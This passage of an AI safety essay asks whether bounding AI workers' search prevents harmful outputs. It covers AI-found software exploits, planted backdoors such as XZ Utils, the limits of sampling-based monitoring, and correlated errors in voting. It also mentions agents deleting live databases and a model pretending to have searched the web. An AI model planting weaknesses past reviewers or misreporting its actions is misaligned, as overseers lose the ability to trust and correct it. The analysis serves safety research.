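The formula is easy to apply to outputs, but it needs a different probability. Christiano's µ is an imagined process that excludes malicious strategies by definition. For an output, the relevant probability is that of an actual worker producing it in response to a given input. The worker may be malicious, and the probability depends on its training and instructions, so a command that is extremely rare under µ may be the worker's most likely answer.

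For inputs, k measures how carefully an attacker must choose a message. A harmful output, however, may need no attacker, because the worker can produce it unprompted. In that case, the selection can come from running the worker many times and testing its answers.

Christiano's argument about splitting doesn't apply to outputs. It shows that subquestions can be more probable than the question they came from, but it sets no limit on how probable a harmful answer can be. For example, "What is the code for the safe?" is a simple question, and a worker who knows the code can answer it without any search.

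Inside a tree, one worker's output becomes another worker's input. Christiano considered a worker that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker who can't send the phrase directly would have to get another worker to write it. Christiano suggested that workers could vary their wording at random, so that an attacker couldn't make any particular unusual phrase likely. In effect, this keeps the surprisal of the phrase high for every worker that might write it.

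He accepted that the method would fail for a common phrase such as "one more", which workers would write anyway. It also requires that the exact wording not matter to the task. A worker can phrase a report on tram maintenance in thousands of ways, but a worker that has to write a database command may have only one or two that work.

In a related essay, Christiano argued that the difficulty of finding a bad input is more informative than the chance that a random input is bad. He reasoned that if finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will run into one in practice. This shifts the focus from surprisal to the difficulty of search. The shift is reasonable when an attacker has to find the input from scratch, but it depends on nobody having found one already.

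## Exploits are found, backdoors are designed

Nobody can tell how hard a short exploit was to find by looking at it, so the best evidence comes from searches with recorded costs. In 2026, security researchers published the costs of searches run by AI models. Two of those searches found short outputs that people had missed for years.

A backdoor is a deliberate change that gives its author hidden access or influence. It can be even shorter than an exploit, but its author chooses where to put the weakness and so may hardly need to search.

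### A thousand runs for one crash

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe using it to look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can abuse. The oldest one they report had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lets an attacker use a few network packets to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the internet's usual protocol for exchanging data. The attacker could repeat this whenever the machine restarts.

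The crash depends on two programming mistakes. When another computer reports which data it has received, OpenBSD checks only one end of the reported range, which is usually harmless. The second mistake makes the system write to an invalid place in memory, but only if a number is both below one limit and above a higher one. This can happen because the numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, like the odometer of a car. The missing check lets an attacker send a number so far out of range that both comparisons give the wrong result. Someone who noticed only one of the mistakes could reasonably have ignored it.

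In each run, a copy of the model got the source code, an isolated computer to experiment on, and a short request to find a vulnerability. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, and the run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

To work out what a searcher should expect to pay, suppose that each run costs c and has a probability p of finding the flaw, whatever happened in earlier runs. Let N be the average number of runs needed. The searcher always pays for one run, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they are back where they started. So

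N = 1 + (1 − p)N

which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost is therefore

c / p

The average run on OpenBSD cost at most $20. If one run in a thousand succeeds, the expected cost of a success is at most $20 / 0.001, or $20,000. The $50 figure is the cost of a single run, before dividing by the chance of success.

One success in a thousand runs gives only a rough estimate of p. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so at $20 a run, the expected cost could be from about $3,600 to $800,000.

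Each agent concentrated on a different file, so an agent with the right file may have had a good chance of finding the flaw when the others probably had almost none. A hint about where to look can therefore save a lot of money. If it raises p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the expected cost falls from $20,000 to $200. The same caution applies to later tests in which small models found the flaw, because researchers had first shown them the relevant code.

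The cost also depends on which flaws the searcher will accept. The thousand runs produced several dozen other findings, so a searcher who would have accepted any of them would have paid roughly $500 for each. But Carlini and colleagues considered the 27-year-old flaw the most critical of the OpenBSD findings, and a searcher who needed a flaw that serious would have had to pay for many of the others as well.

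The searches relied on a good test for bugs. They concentrated on memory errors partly because software tools can detect them reliably. The team sent 112 bugs found by an earlier Claude model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. A bug's severity is harder to test. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

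Even a good test misses a flaw if the searcher never tries an input that triggers it. FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, had a flaw that was exploitable in principle for 16 years. Researchers often test FFmpeg by feeding it millions of random video files and watching for crashes. But this flaw appears only when a single picture has tens of thousands of separate parts, and random testing never produced such a picture. Ordinary video has a handful of parts per picture. Mythos Preview found the flaw, along with several others, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000.

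The FFmpeg flaw also shows that some harmful inputs are long. A bounded worker limited to a hundred tokens could not write out such a video, but it might be able to write a short program that generates one, if it had access to a computer to run it.

### Ten hours and $25 for WordPress

WordPress is software for running websites, with an estimated 500 million or more installations. Exploit brokers, firms that buy and resell exploits, reportedly pay up to $500,000 for a remote code execution (RCE) exploit that lets someone run code on a WordPress site without an account. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (July 2026), the security researcher Adam Kues describes finding one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

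The first stage lets a stranger read the site's database. The body of the web request that does this is 656 bytes long, perhaps two hundred tokens, and some of that is spacing. The whole search, including the later stages, took just over ten hours with up to four agents running at a time. Kues puts the cost at about $25.

Several conditions had to hold together for those 656 bytes to work. WordPress can accept a batch of requests, all of which it checks before carrying any out. A malformed request could misalign these two steps, so that WordPress checked a request under one set of rules and carried it out under another. This could do damage only because another part of WordPress put a value straight into a database query, relying on the earlier check to have made it safe. The batch feature was not supposed to accept the kind of request that reaches this part, but the model found that the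 misalignment could get around that restriction as well.

The number of conditions matters less if a searcher can confirm each one separately, as with the safe whose dial clicks at every correct digit. Kues's agents had the source code, so they could work out what each part did before they had a complete exploit. To check the result, Kues then set up a fresh WordPress site and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes.

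The model could read the database but could not yet control the site, because WordPress stores passwords and similar secrets as hashes. Getting as far as creating an administrator account took about four more hours. The longer chain combined WordPress's handling of embedded links, unpublished design changes and damaged page hierarchies. It still fitted into two web requests, but Kues needed much longer than four hours to understand it.

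Even running code on the site doesn't give an attacker control of the whole server. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a further chain that does. The security company Calif built it in under an hour with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, while a skilled attacker would usually need a few weeks.

The $25 figure needs the same caution as the $50 figure for OpenBSD. Kues calculated it as a share of a $200 monthly subscription, and OpenAI may have spent more or less on the computation, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* calls it the cost of computing resources. Kues also reports one success without saying how many similar attempts failed. If one attempt in twenty works, the expected cost of a success is $500. Even if only one in a thousand works, it is $25,000, a twentieth of the brokers' top price.

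The search relied partly on Kues's experience. The instructions told the model to keep several approaches going and to record which ones were blocked. They also required the exploit to work on a typical installation, because Kues had seen models invent unrealistic settings to get a result. And they stated as fact that WordPress contained such a vulnerability, which Kues could not have known. The ten hours therefore cover only the model's work after somebody had chosen the target and described the task well.

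Kues is confident that no human researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI. If so, a person with 15 minutes would have had almost no chance of finding it from scratch. These two cases support the second premise behind bounded workers, at least for a worker who starts with no hint.

### One equals sign in the Linux kernel

In November 2003, an intruder added two lines to a public copy of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They looked like a routine check for invalid input. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare two values, while one changes a value. The intruder wrote one where a reader would expect two, so a line that seemed to check whether the user was the administrator instead gave the user administrator status. As Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013) explains, any program could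 have gained complete control by calling a particular function in a way that was supposed to be invalid.

This took very little searching. C programmers know the difference between the two signs, and many have mixed them up. The intruder had to find a place where the mistake would look natural and do something useful, which probably took some thought. But they could choose what the code should do and then write it, whereas the searchers in the OpenBSD and WordPress cases had to find an existing flaw.

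They failed to get the change accepted. *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled* (Lemos, 2003) reports that security features of the repository software, BitKeeper, detected the change within 24 hours. Every legitimate change in the public copy linked to a matching record in the main repository, but this one did not. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) quotes the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet explaining that this made it stand out immediately.

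The code was less conspicuous. In a reply on the kernel developers' mailing list, Ladd (2003) quotes Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, admitting he had missed the single equals sign. Other developers spotted it once they were looking at the suspicious change. If the intruder had sent the same two lines through the normal approval process, the link would have been present, and a reviewer would have had to notice the problem in the code. A reviewer might have noticed, since the function had no reason to touch the user's identity, but detection would have been much less certain.

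### The full stop in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in many versions of Linux. The person who sabotaged it in 2024 put far more work into getting changes accepted, one of which was a single full stop.

When a developer builds XZ Utils from its source code, a script checks whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can reach. The script does this by trying to build a tiny test program. A stray full stop in the test program made it invalid, so the build always failed and the script always treated Landlock as unavailable. That one character turned off a protection for anyone who used the script. It is hard to see on a screen, and its author could have called it a typo.

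The main backdoor was much longer than the full stop, with tens of thousands of bytes of compiled code hidden in files supposedly there for testing. On some systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Designing it took considerable skill, but its author could test most of it on their own machines and did not have to wait for somebody else to make a mistake they could exploit.

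Getting the backdoor into a release took more than two years. An account named Jia Tan began sending useful changes in late 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to approve changes and publish new versions, and released the first version with the backdoor in February 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the following month after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

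Jia Tan spent the two years getting permission to add the characters, rather than searching for the right ones. A limit on how long each worker can think doesn't directly prevent that. A coding agent that already has the right to change a project's code starts where Jia Tan was after two years. If the agent wanted to plant a backdoor, a bounded worker could easily type a full stop in the right place.

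The backdoor would still have to get past whoever reviews the change, which is hard to test in advance. Its author can check privately that it works, but cannot submit ten versions to the same reviewers to see which one they miss. A single failure may lead them to examine everything else from that author. After Freund's discovery, developers reviewed Jia Tan's earlier work and found the full stop.

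### Constants that only their author can exploit

A reviewer can at least see a stray full stop, but some backdoors would be undetectable even to someone who examined every character, because the version with the backdoor looks exactly like one without it.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers, which encryption programs need to make secret keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006 with constants from the National Security Agency (NSA). The constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve common in cryptography. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a whole number, but no one knows a feasible way to recover that number from the result, so this multiplication is a candidate one-way function.

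Whoever picks the constants can choose a secret number d first, and then calculate Q so that

P = dQ

At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a hidden number s and releases most of the result, sQ, as its random output. It also multiplies P by s to get its next hidden number. Someone who knows d can turn the released value into the hidden one, because

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces. The output omits 16 bits of sQ, so they first have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

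Someone who chooses d can therefore rig Q with a single short calculation. Anyone else needs about 2^128 steps to find d with the best published methods, roughly as many as guessing a 128-bit encryption key. The search is this long even though the important part of Q is only 256 bits long, and both Q and d would fit into a short message.

Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that somebody might know such a number. They could not say whether anyone did, because nobody can tell from Q alone how its author picked it. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden increased the suspicion.

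In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that somebody had replaced the value of Q. That was the only change to the generator, but if the intruder had chosen the new value in the way described above, they could have read connections that were supposed to be private.

As with XZ Utils, getting Dual_EC_DRBG accepted was probably the hard part. It was slow, and programmers had little reason to choose it. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a backdoor in its products.

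### Suspicious constants with an ordinary origin

The NSA had also supplied constants for a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor there too. Each curve has a seed, a 160-bit string that determines part of its equation. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

Rigging these curves would have been much harder than rigging Dual_EC_DRBG. A hash function turns each seed into part of the curve, so an author cannot pick a weak curve and work backwards to its seed. They have to try seeds until one produces a weak curve. Such a backdoor would be short but hard to find, even for the person planting it. The NSA would also have to know of a weakness that other cryptographers had missed.

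The main lead on where the seeds came from was the memory of Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who provided them. He recalled hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but not its exact wording. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023) therefore presented the problem as a password-cracking challenge, in which people would guess English sentences and check whether the hashes matched. The cryptographer Steve Weis had already spent several years looking for an explanation.

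In October 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the answer in under half an hour. According to Inc. Russia, the employee who set the task had not told the model about the joke. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. The odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 5,810. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point, which was the time on the computer's clock.

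The seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, was the 1,842nd candidate from a program started on 16 August 1997. The seed looks like 160 random bits, but two years contain only about 63 million possible starting seconds, or 26 bits, and the candidate's position adds about 11 more. An ordinary computer can search that range within hours once someone suspects the right generator. No amount of computation would help someone looking for a sentence behind the seeds, because no sentence produces them. The half hour also doesn't include the years that people had spent on the joke, and the model may have been lucky not to hear about it.

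A very good test, which anyone can do, is to enter the time, run the generator and check whether it produces the published seed. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did this with a new program.

The result makes a backdoor far less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion seeds to choose from, or about 30 bits. The best-known proposal for rigging the curves required 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many seeds.

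No one has explained why the original program skipped about half of the candidates that seem to meet all the requirements, including an earlier one for P-256. Valsorda wonders whether the program had a bug, and allowed for that possibility by assuming 16 candidates instead of one. Infobae reports that nobody yet knows how the NSA chose another set of constants, the base points, for four of the curves.

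### Which short actions are hard to find

Many exploits are short but hard to find, because the attacker has to work with mistakes that somebody else made. Few backdoors fit that description. A rigged curve would have been an exception, but the main difficulty in planting an ordinary backdoor is getting access to the code and getting the change accepted. Limiting how much each worker can search may therefore keep a worker from finding a new exploit, but it gives little protection against a worker that writes code and tries to plant a weakness. Protection against planted weaknesses depends on who reviews the code and whether anyone can check where its constants came from.

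| Case | Output | Search | Available test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD crash | A few packets | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | The machine crashes |
| WordPress, first stage | 656 bytes | Part of a search of just over 10 hours, about $25 in all | A test site reveals its data |
| Linux backdoor, 2003 | Two lines, with one equals sign instead of two | Very little | Easy for the code, poor for whether reviewers will notice |
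| XZ Utils, Landlock change | One full stop | Very little, after more than two years of gaining trust | Easy for the code, poor for whether reviewers will notice |
| Dual_EC_DRBG constant, if rigged | 256 bits | One calculation for the author, about 2^128 steps for anyone else | Predictions match the generator's output |
| Origin of the P-256 seed | A date and time, and a position in a list | Under half an hour, after years on a wrong lead | The generator reproduces the seed exactly |

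## Finding a harmful action by chance

The researchers who found the OpenBSD and WordPress flaws were looking for them. A worker could also do harm by accident, without comparing alternatives. Any one accident may be very unlikely, but a large system has many opportunities for one to happen.

Suppose each call to a worker has a probability p of producing a harmful action, whatever happened in the other calls. The chance that N calls all avoid it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

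1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of harmful actions is Np. When that is much less than one, it is also close to the chance of seeing any at all. For a billion calls:

| p | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10^-10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 63% |
| 10^-8 | 10 | 99.995% |

Someone who watched a few thousand calls would almost certainly see no difference between the first row and the last.

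Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. If each answer takes a few hundred forward passes, models run on the order of a trillion passes a day, so an accident with a probability of 10^-12 per pass would happen about once a day.

In practice, p varies from call to call, so the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). A few risky calls can contribute more risk than all the others combined. One call with a 1 per cent chance of a harmful action adds about as much risk as ten billion calls with a chance of 10^-12 each.

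Accidents may also come in clusters. Suppose one deployment in a thousand runs into a situation that makes 10,000 of its billion workers fail, and the others have no failures. The average failure rate is still 10^-8 per worker and the expected number of failures per deployment is still ten, but 99.9 per cent of deployments have none.

### Which accidents are likely

The value of p depends on how common harmful actions are among the outputs that the worker is likely to write in its situation. The share of all possible 20-token strings that are harmful is a poor guide to p, because the worker would essentially never write most of those strings.

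If a worker repairing a storage system picks at random from 50 commands it considers reasonable, and one of them deletes live data, the probability p of picking that command is 2 per cent. The coding agents that wiped databases were in roughly this position.

An exploit usually needs several unusual conditions to hold at once. The probability of that is a product:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

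If four conditions each hold one time in a thousand, p is 10^-12. A searcher who could confirm each condition separately might need only about 4,000 tries, but a worker who isn't searching has to meet all four in a single output. This is probably why millions of random videos never triggered the FFmpeg flaw.

The words "given A" matter because the conditions may share a cause. If one bad habit causes the first two, so that the second holds half the time when the first does, p is 500 times higher and the chance of an accident in a billion calls rises from 0.1 per cent to 39 per cent.

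The probabilities of finding different exploits by chance also add up, and nobody knows how many undiscovered exploits a large piece of software contains. Even a good estimate for one exploit therefore doesn't give the total probability of finding at least one.

### How many queries people could check

Christiano roughly estimated how many random queries people could write and check for attacks, meaning messages that make a worker stop cooperating. One person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce about two million.

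He felt fairly safe with 10^8 random queries and unsafe with numbers like 10^30, but he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Ten people would need 50 years to write 10^8 queries at that pace, though he thought some deliberate selection would turn up attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.

These are one researcher's judgements, and he had in mind a thoughtful worker who had been briefed on the known dangers. They also concern queries that corrupt a worker, so they don't apply to harmful outputs.

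A random test that finds no attacks only sets an upper limit on how often they occur. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random queries contain no attack is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so the test rules out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. Two million queries without an attack would not rule out a rate of 1.5 in a million. Even 10^8 would not rule out a rate of 3 in 10^8, or 30 attacks in a billion queries of the same kind.

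### Reliability amplification

Splitting a task among workers can make accidents more likely. If ten workers each make one decision, and a single bad decision spoils the answer, an error rate of 1 per cent per worker becomes 9.6 per cent for the group.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several workers that usually behave well into a more reliable group. His example was a person who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He wanted a group of such people to fail on only one day in a billion.

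In his scheme, three workers discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If one worker has gone wrong, the other two should outvote it. If each worker goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε²

If ε is one in a million, the group's chance of failing on any one decision is 3 × 10^-12. Over a billion decisions, a single worker would fail about 1,000 times, while the group would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing even once.

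Suppose that one situation in ten million makes every worker fail. All three vote for the same bad action, and the group fails about 100 times in a billion decisions. Using 300 workers would still leave those 100 failures. Christiano treated these shared failures as a separate problem, which security amplification was meant to solve.

Krishnamaneni (2026) works through a case with more frequent errors in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. Nine workers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.96 per cent of the time. But if faulty shared evidence affects 10 per cent of cases and raises each worker's error rate to 80 per cent in those cases, the majority is wrong 11.57 per cent of the time overall.

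Agreement is then a poor sign that the answer is right. When the faulty evidence misleads each worker 90 per cent of the time, about 24 per cent of unanimous votes are wrong. A supervisor who checks only close votes misses all of these errors, and in this case does worse than one who checks the same number of votes at random.

*Model Capability Dominates*, a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much a set of correlated votes is worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) puts the effective number of votes at

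N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is ever worth more than 3.3.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. These results are about answering questions, and nobody knows how well they apply to rare harmful actions. But a tree built from copies of one model probably has more shared errors than a mixture of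 15 models.

Voting can work extremely well when errors are scattered. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used tiny workers to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to separate workers and collected votes until one answer was k votes ahead. If a worker is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

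1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For workers that are right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in the whole puzzle. A lead of four gives a 99 per cent chance of no errors. The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. To reduce shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues also threw out answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, which may mean the reasoning is wrong too.

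Each move in the puzzle has one correct answer, so good workers agree without discussion. Christiano pointed out that open-ended tasks are harder. If a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and workers choose at random and can't recognise each other's good answers, voting can't bring the error rate below 1 per cent. His scheme also assumes the workers are about equally able, since a much cleverer bad worker could sway the others.

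### Measuring the probability of rare outputs

The most direct way to estimate p is to run the model on realistic inputs and count the harmful outputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

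The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The researchers predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system. Rarer behaviour is a more basic problem for the method. The researchers point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and the formula gives it a 9.5 per cent chance.

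#### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling avoids this problem by sampling from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the change. If an output is a thousand times more likely under the altered distribution, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early version of this problem in models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular token. They found the true probabilities, between 10^-9 and 10^-5, from about four billion samples, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

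Importance sampling did best. The methods it beat included one that fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to rare cases, without looking for a triggering input. Wu and Hilton remained interested in that approach because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. For example, if a model outputs a hash of its input, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but easy to estimate the probability of that hash.

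Their experiments covered only single tokens, models that always choose their most likely output, and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) still used small models and the same range of probabilities. They found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, which is the worst kind of mistake for a safety case.

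Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They altered a model's internal values to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the results for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4.

They also showed that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, choosing the most likely token at every step, and 1.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. The requests asked for harm, so these answers weren't accidental, but they show that a model that seems to refuse may still have a small probability of complying.

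Innocent changes of wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request about making people feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3 when another model rephrased it. The smaller estimate is far too low to check against 10,000 samples, so it may be very inaccurate. Even so, an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to how a worker will behave when thousands of other workers phrase its instructions. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

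#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to predict the worst case in a much larger set. They measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous queries, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

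When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tried for this task, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion calls would require a factor of a million. They also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, so they did not count other texts that give the same information.

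*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no access to a model's internals. It starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, six rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a million. The paper reports tests on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

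The behaviours they measured were mild, namely very long answers and, for the ten open-weight models, repetitive ones. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

#### Proven bounds

All of these methods give estimates that could be wrong in either direction. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. It treats all possible answers to a prompt as a branching tree, where each branch adds a token with a known probability. A search guided by the model's internal values looks for harmful branches. The true probability is at least the combined probability of the harmful branches found, even if the search misses many others.

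In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. A search that generated 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10^-7. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and showed only that the probability was probably below 5.2 per cent. This upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower limit from the search.

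In other experiments the proven minimum ranged from about 10^-34 to 10^-6, and in a few it was zero. Each minimum applies to a single prompt. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

A developer can use a minimum like this to show that a model is too dangerous to use, but needs a maximum to show that it is safe. With plain sampling, the developer would need about three trillion clean calls, 3,000 times the billion in the example, to support a claim that accidents happen less than once in 10^12 calls. For accidents this rare, the case for safety has to rest mainly on arguments about how many unusual conditions a harmful action needs.

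## Using an action that someone else has already found

An exploit that depends on four unusual conditions is very unlikely to turn up by accident, but a worker that has read it somewhere can simply type it. Whoever found it has already paid the search cost, including the failed attempts. If the search cost C, each use costs r, and people use the result k times, the average cost per use is

C / k + r

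The search that found the OpenBSD crash cost less than $20,000. An attacker who used the result against 10,000 machines would have paid less than $2 per machine for the search.

### Hellman's trade-off between time and memory

*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) shows how much time an attacker can save later by searching in advance. The attacker wants to find secret encryption keys from among N possible keys, and has the same fixed message encrypted with each target's key.

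Trying every key takes about N steps for each new target and needs almost no memory. Alternatively, the attacker can encrypt the message with all N keys in advance and store the results in a sorted table. Finding a key then takes about one step, but the table has N entries.

Hellman's method lies between these extremes. Let f(K) be the result of encrypting the fixed message with key K and shortening the output to the length of a key. Because f(K) can itself be used as a key, the attacker can apply f to it again. To make a chain, the attacker starts from a random key, applies f to it t times, and stores only the first and last values. A table contains m of these chains.

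To find a target's key K, the attacker calculates f(K) from the encrypted message and keeps applying f until the result matches the stored end of a chain. K is then probably in that chain, one place before f(K), so the attacker recalculates the chain from its start up to that point. Ignoring small constant factors, this takes t steps.

Two chains that reach the same value are identical from then on, so they cover the same keys twice. This overlap becomes serious once mt² exceeds N. At mt² = N, one table covers roughly 1/t of the keys, so the attacker makes t tables, each with a different way of shortening the output. Together they have M = mt entries, and searching them all takes T = t² steps. Therefore

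TM² = t² × (mt)² = (mt²)² = N²

Making the tables takes about N steps, because there are t of them and each requires mt.

Suppose N is 2^48. Setting m and t to 2^16 gives T = M = 2^32. At a million steps per second, trying every key would take about nine years, but with the tables the attacker needs 72 minutes. The tables have 4.3 billion entries of 12 bytes each, or about 52 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Four times as much memory cuts the time by a factor of 16, to about four and a half minutes, so a worker with 15 minutes could find the key.

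The method sometimes fails because some keys are in none of the tables. Barkan, Biham and Shamir, in *Rigorous Bounds on Cryptanalytic Time/Memory Tradeoffs*, give a success rate of about 55 per cent for a random function. They also prove that, under some natural assumptions, no method of this general kind can do much better than Hellman's trade-off.

Preparing the tables takes as long as trying every key once, so it makes little sense for a single target. With k targets, the average is N/k + T steps per target. In the example, an attacker with 65,536 targets would need as many steps per key for preparation as for lookup. Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine could reduce the cost of breaking the Data Encryption Standard, which had 56-bit keys, from about $5,000 per key to about $10. The machine would need about a year of preparation and then 100 keys to break every day.

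A limit on a worker's time is therefore a poor guide to what it can find unless its memory is limited too. Bounded workers don't remember the other pieces of the task, but they may still know a great deal from before the task began, and they may be able to consult a table that someone else has made.

### Known and unknown vulnerabilities

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are also a kind of memory. They hold much of what people have published, including descriptions of software flaws and exploits for them. Unlike Hellman's tables, they may return a garbled answer, and nobody can list everything in them. But if an exploit appeared many times in the training data, its surprisal under the model may be only a few bits, however long the exploit took to find.

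A model can also use published knowledge that somebody gives it during a task. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, measured how much this helped GPT-4, then a leading model. They gave it a web browser, a terminal and other tools, and asked it to exploit 15 publicly known flaws in copies of real software. It exploited 13 of them within five tries when given the published description of each flaw, and one without the descriptions.

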